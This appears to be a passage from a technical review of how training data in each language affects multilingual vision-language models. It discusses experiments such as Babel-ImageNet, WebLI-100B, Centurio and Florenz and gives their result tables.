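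It is unclear whether this curation would help the lowest-resource languages. Filtering discards text, and the smallest collections in the study were Hindi, with 25 billion tokens, and Bengali, with 39 billion. A collection of 770 million tokens is too small to discard much of it. The curation also included rewriting documents with a language model, which creates new text, so the study does not fully separate the effects of quality and quantity.

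Translation can provide more text, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the source documents. In *ÜberWeb*, adding translations of random English documents barely helped, while adding translations of carefully selected ones raised scores by 5.1%. Translation also requires a system that already handles the language well.

### From text to images

A model with a lower loss in Swahili predicts Swahili text better, but it may still fail to connect *mbuzi* with a photograph of a goat. Text loss also would not have reflected most of the improvement that the larger InternVL models showed with images in *MVL-SIB*.

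Adding languages may also affect performance differently in multimodal training, where Geigle and colleagues found no sign of the curse of multilinguality. Text experiments can't show whether captions could make up for scarce text. A few thousand captioned photographs might teach a model the Swahili words for common objects more efficiently than millions of tokens of news, or they might be useless if the backbone can barely process Swahili.

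## Babel-ImageNet and WebLI-100B: the effect of image-text data in each language

Researchers have mostly used contrastive encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP to study how much captions in a language matter. The first evidence covering many languages was a correlation, and a later experiment changed the training data.

### Babel-ImageNet

ImageNet is a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with labels in English. In *Babel-ImageNet*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2023) found labels for these classes in other languages using BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that links words by meaning. Matching by meaning avoids a common error in machine translation, which might translate the ImageNet class "walking stick", an insect, as the word for a cane. They found at least 10 labels in each of 298 languages. They then tested models in 100 of those languages, plus English, measuring how often each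 model chose the right label for a photograph.

The number of labels per language ranges from 18 in Oromo to 973 in Finnish, and Geigle and colleagues used it to sort the languages into four groups. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Very low (%) | Low (%) | Middle (%) | High (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H-14 | 13.8 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 77.0 |
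| mSigLIP | 17.3 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| M-CLIP L-14 | 19.8 | 29.7 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| NLLB-SigLIP large | 40.6 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 52.0 |

A model has fewer wrong answers to choose from in Oromo than in Finnish, so these figures understate the drop in accuracy. With 100 labels per language, OpenCLIP scored 94.1% in English and 26.3% in the low-resource group.

The multilingual versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, were trained on LAION-5B, a public set of about 5 billion image-text pairs. The rank correlation between the number of pairs in a language and OpenCLIP's accuracy in it was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The true relationship may be stronger, because languages with little data also had easier tests. The counts are also imperfect. LAION-5B is listed as having about 5 million Xhosa captions, nearly as many as Basque,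 probably because of errors in language identification.

The correlation can't show that more captions caused the higher accuracy. Languages with many captions usually also have plenty of text, and OpenCLIP's text encoder started as XLM-R, a text model already trained on about a hundred languages.

### Learning a language without its captions

M-CLIP also starts from XLM-R but learns by distillation, in which one model is trained to copy another's output. Its developers translated 7 million English captions into 48 languages. They then trained XLM-R, without images, to give each translation the same vector that an English CLIP model gave the original.

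Sinhala was not among the 48 languages, and LAION-5B has only about 13,000 Sinhala pairs. M-CLIP L-14 still scored 36.4% in Sinhala, while OpenCLIP H-14 scored 5.3%. Both started from the same version of XLM-R, whose training data included roughly 245 million tokens of Sinhala text. M-CLIP evidently kept much of what XLM-R had learned from that text, and OpenCLIP's longer training on mostly English captions may have erased it. The tradeoff was that M-CLIP was less accurate in English and other high-resource languages.

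NLLB-SigLIP did even better in the lowest groups. It combines the text encoder of a translation system for 200 languages with SigLIP's image encoder, which stays fixed. Its developer trained the text encoder on only 100,000 captioned images, with the captions translated into all 200 languages. MEXMA-SigLIP2, a later model for 80 languages, also joins a multilingual text encoder to an existing image encoder.

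Geigle and colleagues also tried to improve OpenCLIP one language at a time. They added small layers to its text encoder and trained them on 100,000 machine-translated captions, which took three hours on one consumer graphics card. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to 38.7% in Sinhala, and from 0.7% to 24.7% in Lao, where the original score was no better than guessing. But accuracy fell from 47.8% to 45.9% in German and from 40.9% to 33.6% in Chinese.

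Matching translated captions to English ones, without using the images, gave the best results. With ordinary translated sentences instead of captions, Sinhala reached only 17.1%. A modest number of captions can therefore improve a model considerably, even in Lao, which made up only about 17 million tokens of XLM-R's training data. But making those captions required a translation system that already supported the language.

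### One, ten and a hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data directly. They collected WebLI-100B, 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering by language or quality, and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs from it. They trained SigLIP models on all three sets. The image encoders had roughly 90 million, 300 million or 600 million parameters, and the larger ones were paired with larger text encoders.

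Every model was trained on 100 billion image-text pairs in total, counting repeats, so training covered the smallest set 100 times and the full set once. For a given model size, computation was the same and only the number of distinct pairs changed.

The test was XM3600, which has 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages. The model has to find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption. Recall is how often the top-ranked result is correct, and random guessing would score about 0.03%. Wang and colleagues counted seven of the languages as low-resource: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu. Each makes up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the web pages in the data, compared with 35% for English. The cut-off is rather arbitrary, since Croatian counts as high-resource at 0.284%.

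The table converts the published error rates into recall. The group figures average both directions of the test, but the Telugu figures are only for finding the right caption for an image.

| Languages | Image encoder parameters | 1 billion pairs (%) | 10 billion (%) | 100 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 high-resource | 90 million | 36.3 | 44.6 | 44.5 |
| | 300 million | 44.5 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
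| | 600 million | 46.6 | 56.9 | 58.2 |
| 7 low-resource | 90 million | 8.8 | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| | 300 million | 12.3 | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| | 600 million | 13.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Telugu | 90 million | 1.9 | 12.9 | 19.5 |
| | 300 million | 3.9 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| | 600 million | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the step from 10 to 100 billion pairs, which helped low-resource languages more than high-resource ones. In the largest model, recall rose by 2.8 points for low-resource languages and 1.3 for high-resource languages. But the step from 1 to 10 billion raised recall far more, by 12.9 and 10.3 points respectively.

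Telugu gained unusually much from additional training data. When the data grew from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs, the largest model's recall in finding the right caption rose by 7.8 points in Telugu, 4.5 in Bengali, 2.7 in Swahili and 1.7 in Hindi. In Maori, it stayed at about 1%.

These comparisons are valid only within a language. The largest model's caption recall was 50% in English and 70% in Croatian, although English has over a hundred times as many pages. Hebrew and Hindi have similar shares of the data, but recall was 69% in Hebrew and 39% in Hindi. Native speakers wrote the XM3600 captions separately in each language, so some languages may have more distinctive captions.

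### Larger models need more pairs

Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised low-resource recall by 4.6 points with 1 billion image-text pairs and by 12.2 points with 100 billion. For Telugu, the gains were 1.7 and 15.2 points. High-resource languages gained at least 10 points in both cases. In text-only experiments, too, adding parameters helped little when a language had too little text.

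Data and model size can both limit results. In low-resource languages, the largest model was still 4.1 points ahead of the middle one on the full dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that model size was not a bottleneck in their experiments, because more data kept improving results on images from under-represented places, but that improvement doesn't rule out a limit from model size.

### Raising seven languages to 1%

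In another experiment with the middle-sized model, Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven languages to 1% of the training examples and took the other 93% from the original mix. The table shows the model's recall in finding the right image for a caption after training on the full dataset.

| Language | Original share of pages | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maori | 0.001% | 0.4 | 3.8 |
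| Telugu | 0.036% | 17.0 | 19.9 |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 10.4 | 21.8 |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 16.3 | 25.1 |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 22.7 | 26.7 |
| Hebrew | 0.240% | 45.9 | 48.4 |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 20.0 | 20.8 |

Rebalancing raised low-resource recall, averaged over both directions, from 25.0% to 29.9%, slightly above the largest model's recall without rebalancing. On the 10-billion-pair set, it raised recall from 22.9% to 28.0%, a larger gain than using ten times as much data gave. On the smallest set, it raised recall from 12.3% to 21.2%.

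The gain on the smallest set is surprising, because longer training on that set had not helped. Increasing training from 10 billion to 100 billion examples lowered the middle-sized model's caption recall in Telugu from 4.7% to 3.9%. Rebalancing raised it to 19.0%, presumably with the same Telugu pairs, of which there are about 360,000 if Telugu's share of pairs matches its share of pages.

The way contrastive models learn may explain this. SigLIP compares every image in a batch with every caption in it, and each batch here had about 32,000 image-caption pairs. Telugu would supply about 12 of those pairs at its original share and over 300 at 1%, so the larger share would give the model much more training in telling one Telugu caption from another.

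Results for Maori improved little even though its share of the training data rose about a thousandfold. A shortage of distinct pairs is probably not the only reason. By the same estimate, the full dataset has around a million Maori pairs. The smallest dataset has fewer Telugu pairs than that, yet the rebalanced model trained on it found the right image for 12.2% of Telugu captions. The Maori pairs may be of poor quality, because Wang and colleagues identified languages by a tag in each web page's code, and a page with a Maori tag can still have English captions.

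NLLB-SigLIP large had already done much better on the same test, finding the right image for 27.7% of Maori captions, 44.8% of Swahili captions and 40.0% of Telugu captions. Its text encoder had learned these languages from translation data, and it needed only 100,000 translated captions to connect them to images. For the lowest-resource languages, a text encoder already trained on the language seems to help more than a very large collection of web captions.

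On the full dataset, rebalancing lowered average recall in the high-resource languages by only 0.3 points, although image-retrieval recall for Japanese fell by 3.0 points. Average error on the mainly Western, English-language tests rose by 0.7 points.

Larger models may avoid some of this loss in English accuracy. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on image-caption pairs in more than 300 languages. The *MetaCLIP 2* slides give a total of 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English. Adding the other languages lowered English accuracy on ImageNet in the ViT-L/14 model but raised it from 80.5% to 81.3% in the larger ViT-H/14. The team also lengthened training in proportion to the added data, so the models did not train less on the English pairs.

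Other developers still favour English. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) took 90% of its image-text pairs from English pages. SigLIP 2 scored 2.6 points higher than the older mSigLIP of the same size on ImageNet in English, but 5.3 points lower at finding the right XM3600 caption for an image. The training methods also differed, so the language mix may not fully explain these differences.

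### English-only filtering

Many developers keep only English captions and then use a CLIP model to discard pairs in which the image and caption don't seem to match. The language filter alone removes all Swahili captions and, by an estimate that Chuang and colleagues cite, about half of the web's content. Without that filter, an English CLIP model would probably still reject most Swahili captions, because it can't reliably match Swahili text to images. On Babel-ImageNet, OpenAI's original CLIP scored 63.4% in English, 4.7% in Swahili and 0.5% in Telugu.

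To test what the CLIP filter removes from data already in English, Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs that had passed the filter with 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. After 30 billion training examples, the filtered data gave a slightly lower average error on the Western tests (22.1% against 23.2%), but a higher error on tests with images from many countries (55.0% against 49.5%).

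Accuracy fell most in identifying where a photograph was taken, dropping from 27.5% to 17.2% on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. The filter also seems to remove images that would help a model learn what homes look like outside the West. This comparison doesn't measure how much the filter hurts performance in other languages, since even the unfiltered set was in English.

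Training languages still make a large difference in current encoders. *Clipstral* (2026) reports that its own model had an average recall on XM3600 of 57.8% in English and 59.7% in the other 35 languages. TIPSv2-L scored 60.1% in English but only 3.7% in the others, probably because it trained mostly on English captions. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of over 30 points between high- and low-resource languages even in MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2, which were both trained on many languages.

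### Little change in PaliGemma

Better retrieval did not noticeably improve a generative model. Wang and colleagues put the image encoders from their middle-sized models into PaliGemma, a VLM from Google. They trained each version on 50 million examples and then fine-tuned it on a range of tasks, keeping the image encoder fixed in one set of runs and letting it change in the other.

| Measure | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
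|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource recall of the original SigLIP model (%) | 12.3 | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| PaliGemma's multilingual score, encoder fixed | 66.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| PaliGemma's multilingual score, encoder trained | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.9 |

Recall on low-resource languages doubled between 1 and 100 billion image-text pairs, but PaliGemma's multilingual score was the same at both sizes. The score fell slightly from 1 to 10 billion pairs and rose by the same amount from 10 to 100 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute such changes to noise.

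The most likely reason is that PaliGemma uses only the image encoder. A contrastive model learns Telugu in its text encoder, which PaliGemma replaces with its own language model. Geigle and colleagues greatly improved OpenCLIP's performance in Sinhala by changing only the text encoder, so the image encoder could already recognise many of the objects. A better image encoder would not have taught the model the Sinhala words for them.

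The score also covers too many languages to show a modest gain in a few. It is the average of three tests: question answering in 8 languages, captioning in 35 languages, and captioning in the 36 languages of XM3600. If XM3600 caption scores rose by 5 points in each of the seven low-resource languages, the XM3600 average would rise by about 1 point and the overall score by only about 0.3. Fine-tuning on each task may also have reduced the differences between encoders.

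The image encoders did learn something from the extra data. With 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion, the middle-sized model's accuracy in identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. PaliGemma could in principle use this knowledge, since it is in the image encoder. But on MaRVL, which tests reasoning about images across languages and cultures, PaliGemma gained less than half a point from the same increase in data. To improve a generative model's Telugu with Telugu captions, developers would probably have to train the connector or the backbone on them.

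## Centurio and Florenz: adding languages during multimodal training

Developers train most VLMs on captions and instructions that are almost entirely in English. This could explain much of the accuracy gap, because a backbone that can process Swahili text may never learn to use the language with images. If so, adding other languages to the multimodal training should raise accuracy in those languages without changing the backbone. Geigle and colleagues tested this in *Centurio* by training a series of models that differed mainly in the languages of their training data.

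### The Centurio experiments

The main experiments used Phi 3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter text model from Microsoft, as the backbone. Geigle and colleagues repeated some of them with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They translated English training data with NLLB, an open translation model, so that every language had the same kind of content. About a fifth of the instruction data involved text inside images, and they left it in English because a translated question would no longer match the picture.

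They kept half of the rest in English and divided the other half equally among 6, 24, 52, 69 or 99 other languages, starting with the highest-resource tier. The total stayed the same, so each added language had about 51,000 examples in the smallest mix but only about 3,100 in the largest. To save computation, they skipped the captioning stage for these first models and trained them directly on instructions.

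The tests covered 13 tasks and 43 languages. The table compares the model trained only on English with the one trained on 100 languages, using average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Tier | All tasks: English only | 100 languages | Tasks where reply language doesn't matter: English only | 100 languages | Language fidelity (%): English only | 100 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (lowest) | 14.4 | 19.3 | 33.0 | 36.1 | 0.2 | 72.9 |
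| T2 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| T3 | 24.4 | 30.7 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 |
| T4 | 23.6 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 2.4 | 97.8 |
| T5 | 28.5 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 6.2 | 98.2 |
| English | 53.6 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Each task covers different languages, so scores can be compared within a tier but not between tiers. This is why T2 can score higher than T5 in the first column.

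The T1 average rose by a third, while the English score fell by only one point. The largest change by far was in language fidelity, measured on XM3600 captions. The English-only model wrote nearly all its captions in English, whichever language was requested, and even a good English caption scores almost nothing when the caption should be in Telugu.

Three of the 13 tasks require an answer in the requested language. Without them, the T1 gain shrinks from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the T5 gain of 5.9 points disappears. For high-resource languages, then, English-only training had taught the model to reply in English but had not noticeably damaged its understanding.

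The model got slightly better at understanding T1 languages. On tasks where the reply language doesn't matter, the gap between T1 and English narrowed from 22.7 points to 18.5, but about a quarter of that narrowing came from a drop in English scores. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, since the English and T1 averages cover different tests. Still, a shortage of non-English instructions seems to account for a small part of the gap.

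Some of the improvement in fidelity carried over to languages that were not in the training data. When the training data included only six other languages, all high-resource, T1 fidelity was 39.1%. With 52 languages, none of them T1, it reached 72.9%, and adding T1 languages did not raise it further. The model seems to have learned a general rule of replying in the language of the question.

### Why an image leads to replies in English

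In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) asked four models the same questions in 14 languages, once with an image and once with a written description instead. With the image, the share of replies in the language of the question was 6 to 14 percentage points lower for LLaVA 1.5 7B and 11 to 19 points lower for the 13-billion-parameter version. For a LLaVA model with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, it was 43 to 53 points lower.

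To find the cause, they trained 14 versions of LLaVA with different backbones, image encoders and data languages. Switching to a backbone with more Chinese or German in its training raised fidelity by 17 points in Chinese and 7 in German. Replacing LLaVA's usual image encoder, CLIP, with one trained without any text lowered fidelity by 20 points in Chinese and 11 in German, even though CLIP learned from English captions, which might have tied images to English.

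Hinck and colleagues also looked inside the models. The visual tokens formed a cluster of their own, away from the text tokens of every language, so the connector was not turning images into something close to English words. They then tried to correct the reply language directly. They took the sentence "Describe this image in detail", ran it through the backbone in the target language and in English, and recorded the output of a layer about a third of the way through:

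shift = output for the target-language sentence − output for the English sentence

Adding this shift at the same layer as the model wrote its answer, without any training, cut the fidelity loss from 8.5 to 3.0 points for LLaVA 1.5 7B and from 17.5 to 10.3 points for the 13B version. The backbone could evidently already write in those languages, and the image had only made it more likely to answer in English.

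One result from Hinck and colleagues contradicts *Centurio*. When they translated the training data, fidelity fell by 16 points in Chinese and 37 in German. They suggest that poor translations may be the cause, but Geigle and colleagues also used a version of NLLB and reached 98% fidelity in T5. In the earlier mBLIP experiment, too, translating some of the answers prevented English replies. Results in two languages are limited evidence against these findings, but the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

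Fixing the problem may not require image data in other languages. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (Pikabea, Lacunza et al., 2025) kept all the image data in English and mixed in about 315,000 text-only examples, many in other European languages. The backbone model, Salamandra, had learned 35 European languages from text.

| Language | English image data only: fidelity (%) | With added text (%) |
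|---|---|---|
| German | 2.7 | 88.7 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 92.9 |
| French | 12.2 | 85.7 |
| Dutch | 5.6 | 91.8 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 52.9 |

This is promising for languages that have some text but no captions, but the added text had to include the language in question. When it left out German, German fidelity was only 5.4%, so almost none of the carry-over seen in *Centurio* occurred. The Russian figure is unreliable. It was 91.5% with a quarter as much added text and 93.3% with twice as much, which suggests that single training runs can differ by tens of points for no obvious reason.

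Pikabea and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of the finished model with those of the original backbone. Fidelity rose above 92% in all five languages, but accuracy on questions about diagrams fell from 75.4% to 57.2%.

Models tend to prefer English when choosing between captions as well as when writing text. *MultiInpaintCOCO* includes a test in which a model chooses between a correct caption in another language and a wrong one in English. Most models preferred the English caption, including contrastive encoders, which don't generate text. The preference was strongest when the correct caption was in Azerbaijani.

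### Why the curse of multilinguality barely appeared

Geigle and colleagues concluded that adding languages reduced performance only negligibly. This is clearly true for the T5 languages. Each went from about 51,000 examples to 3,100, and their average score still rose slightly, from 34.0 to 34.4.

The middle tiers show a small cost, though. Each of them did best in the mix where its own languages had just joined, and lost a little as more were added:

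| Tier | Score when its languages joined | Score with 100 languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 29.6 | 28.9 | −0.7 |
| T3 | 32.1 | 30.7 | −1.4 |
| T2 | 34.5 | 32.6 | −1.9 |

These differences are small enough to be noise, but their order is consistent with a language needing more examples when the backbone knows it less well. The losses don't necessarily mean the model ran out of capacity, since each language also had fewer examples.

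The effect was probably not stronger mainly because the backbone had already learned its languages. In text pre-training, a new language brings its own words and grammar, which take up model capacity. Here, each new language added only about 3,000 translated questions and answers, which need very little. The visual skills were also the same in every language, so examples in German could still help with questions in Thai. *Centurio* therefore doesn't contradict the text-only experiments. It shows that adding languages during multimodal training takes little once the backbone has gone through the more demanding text pre-training.

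The next experiment kept all 100 languages and changed the share of English. The T1 score stayed between 18.1 and 19.7 for every share from 1% to 75%, then fell to 15.9 at 90%. At 75% English, each of the other languages had only about 1,600 examples. English accuracy rose steadily with its share, from 48.9 to 54.8. Geigle and colleagues chose 50% English as a compromise. They also found that giving low-resource languages more than an equal share brought no benefit.

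Llama 3 benefited even more than Phi 3.5 from training on 100 languages. It did best on the lowest two language tiers when only 10% of the data was in English.

Other studies differ on whether multilingual training makes models worse in English. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it also improved English answers, raising a text-similarity score from 89.1 to 91.9 for a model built on Qwen3-4B. *Beyond English* (2026) found that fine-tuning robot-control models on multilingual questions about images helped them follow instructions in other languages but made them worse at following English ones.

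### Captions in more languages

Geigle and colleagues then put the captioning stage back. They gave every model the same instruction data in 100 languages and varied only the language of the 1.3 million captions the models trained on first.

| Captions | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 32.6 | 30.7 | 28.9 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| All English | 19.3 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 55.2 |
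| Half English | 22.8 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 30.8 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| 1% English | 22.7 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 55.1 |

English captions did not improve T1 scores. Translated captions raised them by 3.5 points, and T2 scores by 6.2, with almost no loss in English. The half-English mix contained only about 6,600 captions per language, so a few thousand captions seem to help a model in a language that its backbone handles poorly. Doubling that number made no further difference. Some of the gain may arise because XM3600 tests captioning, and these models had been trained to write captions in more languages.

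The captions probably have to train the backbone as well as the connector. Geigle and colleagues trained both during this stage. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* used the captions to train only the connector, and the captioning scores of its multilingual and English-only versions differed by less than a point. A better image encoder also made little difference to PaliGemma's multilingual score. Together, these results suggest that the backbone has to learn most of what a model needs to know about a low-resource language.

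### Reading text in images

Signs, charts and documents add another difficulty, because the model has to recognise the letters before it can understand the words. Geigle and colleagues built a test called SMPQA from computer-generated charts with labels in 11 languages. In one part, the model answers yes-or-no questions that mention a label, and in the other, it reads a label and writes it out. Five of the languages, one from each tier, use the Latin alphabet. The other six are major languages with other scripts.

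For training, the researchers generated 500,000 images of text. The table shows accuracy on the reading task.

| Training | English (%) | Other Latin-script languages (%) | Other scripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images of text | 41.8 | 23.1 | 0.2 |
| All in English | 55.8 | 39.9 | 3.9 |
| Half in English | 53.8 | 41.8 | 7.1 |
| Half in English, image encoder frozen | 47.2 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| 1% in English | 54.8 | 43.5 | 8.0 |
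| More for non-Latin scripts | 54.6 | 41.0 | 9.9 |

The best result for other scripts was 9.9%, compared with 43.5% for Latin-script languages in a different mix. The six languages are all major ones, so a lack of written material can't explain the gap. Even English images helped with other Latin-script languages, which share most of their letters with English, but a model has to learn Thai or Arabic characters separately.

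Doubling the images for each language with a non-Latin script, from 5,000 to 10,000 in the last mix, raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Geigle and colleagues suspect that these scripts need orders of magnitude more data. Reading text in images is also one of the few skills for which training the image encoder clearly matters. Freezing it cut accuracy on non-Latin scripts from 7.1% to 3.5%.

Image resolution is also part of the problem. The finished Centurio models averaged about 31% on the reading task in languages other than English, while Qwen2-VL 7B scored 64.9%. Qwen2-VL 7B processes images at full resolution and probably had far more training images with text.

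### The finished models

Geigle and colleagues used these results to train two larger models, with Aya-Expanse and Qwen 2.5 as backbones. The table shows averages over 14 tasks.

| Model | English | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centurio (Qwen) | 66.6 | 38.1 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 47.0 | 50.9 |
| Centurio (Aya) | 60.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Pangea | 59.8 | 38.5 | 38.6 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 49.9 |
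| Qwen2-VL 7B | 56.8 | 30.6 | 36.8 | 40.5 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 64.4 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 50.5 |

The better Centurio model scored about 8 points higher than Qwen2-VL and InternVL in T1, but it still scored far lower there than in the other tiers. Pangea matched its T1 score with training data in 39 languages, compared with Centurio's 100. Much of Centurio's lead over Pangea in T2 comes from tasks with several images, which Pangea handled badly. Without those tasks, the lead falls from 12.4 points to 3.0.

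Translation quality may be one reason for the weak T1 results. NLLB learned from the same kind of scarce text as the backbones, so its translations are likely to be worst in the languages with the least other training data. Geigle and colleagues argue that better translations would do at least as well, which is plausible, but they had no human-written data to test this. Centurio's training data also lacked four of the seven T1 languages in CVQA, one of the 14 tasks.

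### Florenz: captioning a language without captions

Even translated captions are unavailable for many languages. *Florenz* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2025) tests whether a model can learn to describe images in a language that appears in its training data only in translation tasks.

The Florenz models have 0.4, 1.0, 3.5 and 11.2 billion parameters. Their training data included 10 million images with captions in English and German, and 105 million pairs of sentences translated from English into German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, each matched to a suitable image. French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese therefore appeared only in the translations. Each model size was trained separately on 0.5, 2, 5 and 10 million examples, for a total of 16 runs.

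The researchers then measured the loss on held-out text and fitted a power law:

loss = c · P^a · S^b

P is the number of parameters, S is the amount of training, and c is a constant. The more negative an exponent, the faster the loss falls. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Size exponent (a) | Training exponent (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese captions, never seen in training | −0.16 (−0.19 to −0.13) | −0.04 (−0.08 to −0.01) |
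| Translation into Spanish and Chinese | −0.15 (−0.19 to −0.11) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.15) |
| English and German captions | −0.13 (−0.14 to −0.11) | −0.15 (−0.16 to −0.13) |

For English and German captions, model size and the amount of training mattered about equally. For Spanish and Chinese captions, a model with ten times as many parameters had a 31% lower loss (10^−0.16 = 0.69), while ten times as much training lowered it by only 9%. Spravil and colleagues concluded that this kind of generalisation depends mostly on model size.

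They later withdrew part of that conclusion. The two smaller models use the decoder of Florence-2, a small English VLM, while the two larger ones use Gemma 2, a text model from Google. Before the new training, the Gemma models predicted Spanish and Chinese much better, with an initial loss of 6.02 versus 10.44. In their first formula, they had attributed all of this advantage to size.

The final version, Spravil, Houben and Behnke, in *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning*, adds the initial loss T to the formula for unseen captions:

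loss = c · P^−0.07 · S^−0.04 · T^0.44

The size exponent is now less than half its earlier value, so ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 15%. Going from the Florence-2 models' initial loss to the Gemma models' lowers the loss by 21%. The effects of size and amount of training no longer differ by a statistically clear margin, but the starting model's knowledge of the languages has a clearly larger effect than the amount of training.

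Even this version can't separate the effect of size from that of the backbone very well, because the initial loss takes only two values, one for the two small models and one for the two large ones. The models' captions give a better idea of which mattered more. At first none of the models captioned in an unseen language, and they wrote in English or German instead. They switched only when the researchers supplied the opening words, such as *La imagen muestra* ("The image shows"). The table gives average scores for French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese on XM3600, using CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions.

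| Parameters | Decoder | CIDEr with opening words supplied | CIDEr after training on captions in all six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | Florence-2 | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| 1.0 billion | Florence-2 | 5.6 | 44.7 |
| 3.5 billion | Gemma 2 | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 11.2 billion | Gemma 2 | 26.6 | 46.3 |

The score jumps between 1.0 and 3.5 billion parameters, where the decoder also changes, and then hardly rises as the model triples in size. The jump therefore looks much more like an effect of the backbone than of parameter count. Training the largest model for three times as long lowered its score from 26.6 to 17.7.

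Training on captions in those languages made a far bigger difference. The smallest model scored 40.0 with this training, while the largest scored 26.6 without it. The extra data covered only 166,000 images, and much of the text was machine-translated.

Spanish and Chinese are among the best-resourced languages, and Gemma 2 was probably trained on a good deal of both. The experiment also used millions of translated sentences per language. *Florenz* shows that captioning can carry over to a language through translation, but a backbone trained on very little Wolof would start with a much higher loss, and there would be far less text to translate.

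### Parallel text and models for one language

Most later work agrees with *Centurio* that translated image data helps. For *LRM-LLaVA*, Li, Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on translated questions in ten languages. Some questions included an instruction to translate them into English first. On POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether objects are present in an image, the model scored 86.0% in Croatian, compared with 44.8% for LLaVA 1.5. Guessing would score about 50%, so LLaVA 1.5's main problem was probably that it didn't produce a recognisable yes or no. The languages are Chinese and European languages such as French, Croatian and Czech, although *LRM-LLaVA* describes them as low-resource.

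Fine-tuning on translated data can also make up for a model's smaller size, at least on some tests. In *Înțelegi românește?*, Masala, Leordeanu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 3.1 million Romanian examples, most translated. The last columns show results on HoraVQA, a test of everyday Romanian scenes with questions by native speakers.

| Model family | Small model, 19 tests: before | After | Larger model, untrained | HoraVQA: small model after | Larger model, untrained |
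|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | 40.6 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 53.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B and 4B | 51.3 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 52.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 58.9 |

Masala and colleagues emphasise that their models beat models of the next size up. Three of the four did so on average over the 19 tests, but none did on HoraVQA. Several of the 19 tests come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the higher averages probably reflect practice on a particular format as well as better Romanian. Larger models seem to keep an advantage when the questions are new and require knowledge of the country.

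Masala and colleagues also compared an ordinary Llama 3 backbone with a version trained further on Romanian text. After the same multimodal training, the Romanian version scored only 0.1 points higher. The choice of backbone mattered less here than in *Florenz* because Llama 3 already handled Romanian well, and 3.1 million further examples left little for the extra text to add. The result would probably be different for a language that was rare in the backbone's training data. Translating the text inside the training images added another 1.8 points.

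The evidence on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations but not with images, is more mixed. Han, Mohamed and Elhoseiny (2026), in *M-MiniGPT4*, trained a Llama 3 model on 11 languages and tested it on exam questions with images. Replacing one large set of English image data with translated versions raised the multilingual score from 31.2% to 33.6%. Adding parallel text to otherwise identical English data lowered the score from 32.9% to 32.6%, which doesn't support their recommendation to add it.

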